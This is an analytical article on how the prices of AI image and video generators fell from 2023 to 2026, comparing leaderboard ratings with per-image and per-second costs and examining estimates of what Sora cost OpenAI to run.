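Prices seem to drop soon after a new level of quality appears and then level off, much as Roodman and Bye found for language models. In 2024 the hosting company Replicate charged $5.13 per 1,000 images for the open-weights model Playground v2.5, while the HD version of DALL-E 3 cost $80. *Image Generators in the Arena* rated DALL-E 3 HD barely higher, and in the 2026 ratings Playground v2.5 ties with standard DALL-E 3. The price of standard DALL-E 3's quality had therefore fallen almost eightfold within about a year of its launch. FLUX.1 [schnell] followed in August 2024 and Infinity 8B in February 2025. No model released since then has matched DALL-E 3 for less.

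(The September leaderboard lists Playground v2.5 at $80, so its prices for old open-weights models deserve some suspicion.)

Low-priced image models have still improved in quality. At $5 per 1,000 images, the best model released in 2024 was Luma Photon Flash, which scored 797 points. A year later, FLUX.2 [dev] Flash scored 984 at the same price, so voters should prefer it to the older model about 75% of the time.

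### Fewer steps

Much of the early price decline probably came from running diffusion models in fewer steps. Developers train these models by adding random noise to pictures and teaching a neural network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it. Each step requires a full pass through the network, so a picture made in 50 steps needs roughly 50 times the computation of a picture made in one.

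Distillation reduces the number of steps by training a second model to do in one step what the original does in many. Stability AI's SDXL Turbo, released in November 2023, can make an image in a single step, while the original SDXL typically took 50. FLUX.1 [schnell], from the German company Black Forest Labs, takes one to four steps.

The September leaderboard omits SDXL Turbo but includes SDXL Lightning, ByteDance's distilled version of SDXL. SDXL Lightning costs $1.90 per 1,000 images, compared with $9.00 for SDXL, and has a higher rating. FLUX.1 [schnell] costs $3, while FLUX.1 [pro], the best model in its family at launch, costs $50. The pro version is about 17 times as expensive, but voters should prefer it only about 62% of the time. Some of the price difference is probably profit, because only the schnell version has open weights.

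Developers can't extend this saving indefinitely, because a model must take at least one step. Even a one-step model must process the prompt and convert its result into pixels. This may be why the price of images of DALL-E 3's quality has hardly changed since early 2025.

### More computation per picture

Other changes have pushed costs up. *New Image Generator for OpenAI API* describes GPT Image 1, which does not use diffusion, as autoregressive, meaning it predicts each part of a picture from the parts it has already made, as a language model does with text. In OpenAI's older models, a larger or more detailed picture needs more tokens, and the waiting time and price rise in proportion.

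Models that build pictures from tokens can still be inexpensive to run. Infinity 8B, for example, predicts many tokens at once, starting with a coarse version of the whole picture and then adding finer detail.

Newer models also reason about a request before they draw. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* gives a typical range of $0.04 to $0.35 per picture for GPT Image 2, depending on resolution and prompt complexity. For Nano Banana Pro, Google charges $12 per million tokens of text and reasoning, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning add $0.012 to a $0.134 picture. Reasoning costs $7.50 per million tokens on Nano Banana 2.1, compared with $3.00 on Nano Banana 2. The higher rate would cancel the newer model's lower image price only if it used about 7,500 reasoning tokens per picture.

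GPT Image 2.6 lets developers choose how much the model plans, and uses the highest level by default. A later version of OpenAI's *Image generation* says that more planning can slow down generation but has no separate fee. OpenAI must therefore cover the cost of planning through its other charges or accept a smaller margin.

It is hard to judge from outside how much of the top price reflects computation. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not disclose how GPT Image 2 works. Meta's Muse Image has about the same rating as GPT Image 1.5 at its high setting, for less than a tenth of the price. Unless Meta is heavily subsidising its customers, a picture of that quality can now be produced for much less than $0.13.

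## Video

The AI video company Runway charged between $0.05 and $0.14 a second in mid-2024, far less than Google asked when it began selling video the next year. Runway sold credits in bundles of 1,000 for $10, according to TechRadar's *This AI video generator might be almost as fast as shooting real*, so a credit cost one cent. TechRadar and VentureBeat report how many credits each model used, which gives these prices:

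| Runway model | Released | Price per second |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-1 | 2023 | $0.14 |
| Gen-2 | 2023 | $0.05 |
| Gen-3 Alpha | 2024 | $0.10 |
| Gen-3 Alpha Turbo | 2024 | $0.05 |

Runway charged these rates in its own app. When the company opened its API in September 2024, it charged developers the same $0.05 per second for Gen-3 Alpha Turbo (SiliconANGLE, 2024), so a ten-second 720p clip without sound cost $0.50.

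At launch, Google's Veo 2 cost ten times as much as Runway, so a price series that begins with Veo 2 shows a much steeper fall than one that begins with Runway. Some of the price difference was due to Veo 2's higher quality. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* reproduces the February 2026 ratings from Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. For animating a still picture, Veo 2 had 1,164 points and Runway's later Gen-4 Turbo had 1,047, so voters should prefer Veo 2 about 66% of the time. Veo 2's lead over Runway's 2024 models was presumably larger.

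### Google's list prices

Google's prices for 720p video have moved as follows:

| Model | Date | Price per second | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | February 2025 | $0.50 | no |
| Veo 2 (Gemini API) | April 2025 | $0.35 | no |
| Veo 3 | July 2025 | $0.75 | yes |
| Veo 3 | September 2025 | $0.40 | yes |
| Veo 3 Fast | September 2025 | $0.15 | yes |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | March 2026 | $0.05 | yes |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | April 2026 | $0.10 | yes |
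| Gemini Omni Flash | June 2026 | $0.10 | yes |

Google nearly halved the price of Veo 3 within two months, which is unusual for a model already on sale. In *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*, Google promised that Lite would match the speed of Veo 3.1 Fast at less than half the cost. A week later, it also cut the price of Fast.

Gemini Omni Flash, which can also edit existing clips, is billed by the token. Google counts 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video and charges $17.50 per million:

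5,792 × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.101

A second of video therefore costs about as much as three Nano Banana 2.1 images, even though it contains far more than three frames.

### Is Lite as good as Veo 2?

The price fell tenfold from Veo 2 to Veo 3.1 Lite in about 13 months, a rate of 8.4-fold a year. This counts as a price decline at constant quality only if Veo 3.1 Lite is at least as good as Veo 2.

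Veo 2 and Lite are hard to compare directly because Veo 2 makes silent video and Lite's published ratings are for video with sound. Voters could rate a model much higher than Veo 2 just because its clips have sound. In Arena's February ratings, Veo 3 had 1,340 points with sound and 1,256 without it.

Arena rates Veo 3 Fast without sound at 1,251 points and Veo 2 at 1,165. Both entries appear to be 720p, since Arena labels its 1080p entries separately. The 86-point gap is well outside the margins of error, and at that gap voters would be expected to prefer Veo 3 Fast about 62% of the time. With sound, Veo 3.1 Fast rates slightly higher than Veo 3 Fast.

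Veo 3.1 Lite is roughly as good as Veo 3.1 Fast. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) reports that Lite won 54.6% of comparisons with Fast on 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% on 646 prompts that included a starting picture. The developer ran that test itself, but independent votes give a similar result. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* gave Lite 1,075 points and Fast 1,089, which implies that Lite would win 48% of the time.

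Lite is therefore very probably better than Veo 2, so the tenfold price drop holds at constant quality. The drop is sevenfold in just under a year if measured from Veo 2's lower price on the Gemini API.

Most of this fall may have happened long before Lite appeared. Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) lists Hailuo 02 Standard, from the Chinese company MiniMax, at $2.80 a minute in April 2026, or just under $0.05 a second. Arena rates it 16 points above Veo 2, a difference within the margin of error. MiniMax released the model in June 2025. If it charged the same price then, the price of video of Veo 2's quality fell by about 90% in four months and then barely changed until Lite's launch.

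By November 2026 there was a somewhat cheaper match, Pika H3 Flex, an open-weights model that costs $2.10 a minute with sound, or $0.035 a second. It leads another open model, LTX-2.3 Fast, by 288 points in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. LTX-2.3 Fast's rating without sound in June was about the same as Veo 2's in May, which Artificial Analysis' *Veo 2 Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* put at 1,125. Pika H3 Flex should therefore be well above Veo 2's standard. The price of video at that standard or better fell 14-fold from February 2025 to November 2026, or 4.6-fold a year.

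A looser standard would again give a much faster decline. Agnes-Video-V2.0, from Sapiens AI, cost $0.30 a minute in June, or half a cent a second, a hundredth of Veo 2's launch price. But voters rated it 89 points below LTX-2.3 Fast, so it probably isn't as good as Veo 2.

### What rivals charge

Veo 3.1 Standard still cost $0.40 a second in August 2026, and by then several better-rated models cost much less. These are entries from that month in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which rates clips made from a starting picture:

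| Model | Company | Elo | Price per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (720p) | ByteDance | 1,192 | $0.15 |
| MiniMax H3 (open weights) | MiniMax | 1,185 | $0.13 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | 1,181 | $0.10 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | SpaceXAI | 1,110 | $0.14 |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 1,085 | $0.40 |
| Grok Imagine Video | SpaceXAI | 1,076 | $0.07 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | KlingAI | 1,071 | $0.34 |
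| Veo 3.1 Lite | Google | 1,068 | $0.08 |

Prices are for 1080p where the model offers it, so Lite's price here is $0.08 rather than $0.05. Veo 3.1 costs five times as much as Lite, but voters are expected to prefer it to Lite only 52% of the time. Omni Flash costs a quarter as much as Veo 3.1 and is expected to win 63% of comparisons with it. Developers who stayed with Veo 3.1 got no price cut.

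The frontier price of video has also fallen, unlike that of images. Veo 3.1 led Arena's text-to-video ratings in February 2026 at $0.40 a second. Around the middle of the year, Omni Flash led at $0.10 a second, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*.

By late October, seven models were effectively tied for first place in voter preference in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. Among them, FLUX 3 Max, from Black Forest Labs, cost $2.55 a minute at 720p ($0.04 a second), and ByteDance's new Seedance 2.5 cost $34.12 ($0.57 a second). Seedance 2.5 may offer higher resolution or finer control that the votes don't reflect, but a buyer who only wants a short clip that people like has little reason to pay 13 times as much.

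Sound accounts for part of the price of some models. Runway's *API Pricing & Costs* lists Kling 3.0 Pro, which Runway now resells through its API, at $0.12 a second without sound and $0.17 with it. Comparisons between silent models from early 2025 and current models with sound therefore understate how much the price of silent video has fallen.

Open weights have probably helped lower prices here too. MiniMax released H3 in July 2026 and sells it for $4.80 a minute at 768p. Pika H3 Flex followed in October at less than half that price, and its name suggests that Pika built it on MiniMax's model. Pika's version rates 35 points lower than H3, so voters should still prefer it to H3 45% of the time.

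### Why video takes so much computation

Most video models use diffusion, like many image models, but they remove noise from all the frames of a clip together. Otherwise a face or a moving car could change from one frame to the next. The model first compresses the clip into tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture over several frames. For Wan 2.1, an open-weights model from Alibaba, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, give the number of tokens as

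tokens = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

An 81-frame clip at 720 × 1280 pixels lasts about five seconds and has roughly 76,000 tokens. Attention, in which the model compares every token with every other, takes the most computation. For this clip, each layer of the network makes almost six billion comparisons at every step of noise removal.

The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling a clip's length roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. Google charges only twice as much for a clip twice as long. This mismatch may be one reason Omni Flash limits clips to ten seconds.

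Video prices also rise much less with resolution than attention's computation would. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so attention would need about 81 times as many comparisons, but Veo 3.1 Standard costs $0.60 a second in 4K, only 1.5 times its 720p price. Google probably generates the video at a lower resolution and then enlarges it.

Delavande and colleagues measured how much time and energy several open models need on an Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centres:

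| Model | Clip | Steps | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 81 frames, 720 × 1280 | 50 | 1,875 s | 415 Wh |
| Wan 2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | 81 frames, 720 × 1280 | 50 | 410 s | 91 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 121 frames, 512 × 704 | 40 | 9.7 s | 3.7 Wh |
| AnimateDiff | 16 frames, 512 × 512 | 4 | 0.7 s | 0.14 Wh |

The larger Wan model needs 31 minutes of computing for five seconds of video. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the clip costs about $1.04, or $0.19 per second of video. Electricity makes up about four cents of the clip's cost if a kilowatt-hour costs $0.10. The paper doesn't compare the quality of the clips, so the table can't show how much of LTX-Video's saving comes from lower picture quality.

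If generation costs $0.19 per second of video, a company selling such video at Lite's price would lose money on every clip. But these measurements used default settings, and a seller can greatly reduce the computation by running fewer steps, as with images. A distilled version of the larger Wan model that needed 4 steps instead of 50 would take about 150 seconds to generate a clip, reducing the cost to about $0.015 per second of video.

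Distillation does not always lower video quality. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis's rating for video without sound was 1,275 points for a distilled, four-step version of Cosmos3, Nvidia's open-weights video model, and 1,253 for the full version. A list price of $0.05 can therefore cover the computing cost of a good model, though Google has not published what Veo 3.1 Lite costs to run.

### OpenAI's exit from video

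OpenAI sold Sora 2 to developers for $0.10 per second of video and Sora 2 Pro for $0.30 to $0.70, depending on resolution. In March 2026 it announced that it would close Sora, and the API shut down on September 24. OpenAI's price list from November includes no video model.

Many commentators took the closure as proof that AI companies sell video far below cost. Their main evidence is two estimates of Sora's daily cost, $1 million and $15 million, which have different origins.

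The lower figure comes from *The Wall Street Journal*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* reports it as the approximate cost of running the Sora app. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* instead describes it as the amount Sora was losing, which would equal the running cost only if the app had no revenue.

The higher figure is an outside estimate. getyourdozai's *OpenAI Kills Sora* (2026), an anonymous blog post, puts the peak daily cost at $15 million, or about $5.4 billion a year. It also cites Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, for a cost of about $1.30 per ten-second clip. Fudan University attributes a similar total, more than $5 billion, to *Forbes*, but presents it as Sora's operating costs since launch. If that figure comes from the daily estimate, it can't be right, because OpenAI announced the closure about six months after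 the app's launch, and $15 million a day over that period is less than $3 billion.

The estimate of $15 million a day looks too high. At Mathivanan's estimate of $1.30 a clip, that would pay for 11.5 million clips a day. The app had about one million daily users at its peak, so each would have had to make more than 11 clips a day, which is implausible because the free allowance was about five. The *Journal*'s figure of $1 million a day is compatible with Mathivanan's estimate, since it corresponds to about 770,000 clips, or less than one per user at the peak.

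Reports often compare these costs with revenue of $2.1 million, which makes the loss look larger than it was. That figure, which Outlook Respawn traces to a site called Megaone AI, covers only in-app purchases. It excludes API sales and revenue from subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, those subscribers brought in most of Sora's revenue.

OpenAI clearly subsidised the app, because it gave clips away, but it is much less certain that it subsidised developers. Mathivanan's estimate of $1.30 per clip is $0.13 a second, so OpenAI would have lost three cents on each second it sold to developers at $0.10. The estimate appears to assume 40 minutes of chip time per clip at about $2 an hour, and if either number is slightly too high, OpenAI would have made a profit. OpenAI may also have closed a profitable API because it had better uses for the chips.

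Sora's prices had already stopped being competitive. In the June 2026 ratings for video with sound, Sora 2 had 1,080 points, Grok Imagine Video 1,078 and Lite 1,075. Grok Imagine cost $0.07 a second and Lite $0.08. Sora 2 Pro cost $0.50 a second and was rated slightly below all three. Most developers who had to leave Sora in September could therefore switch to a model that was about as good for less money.
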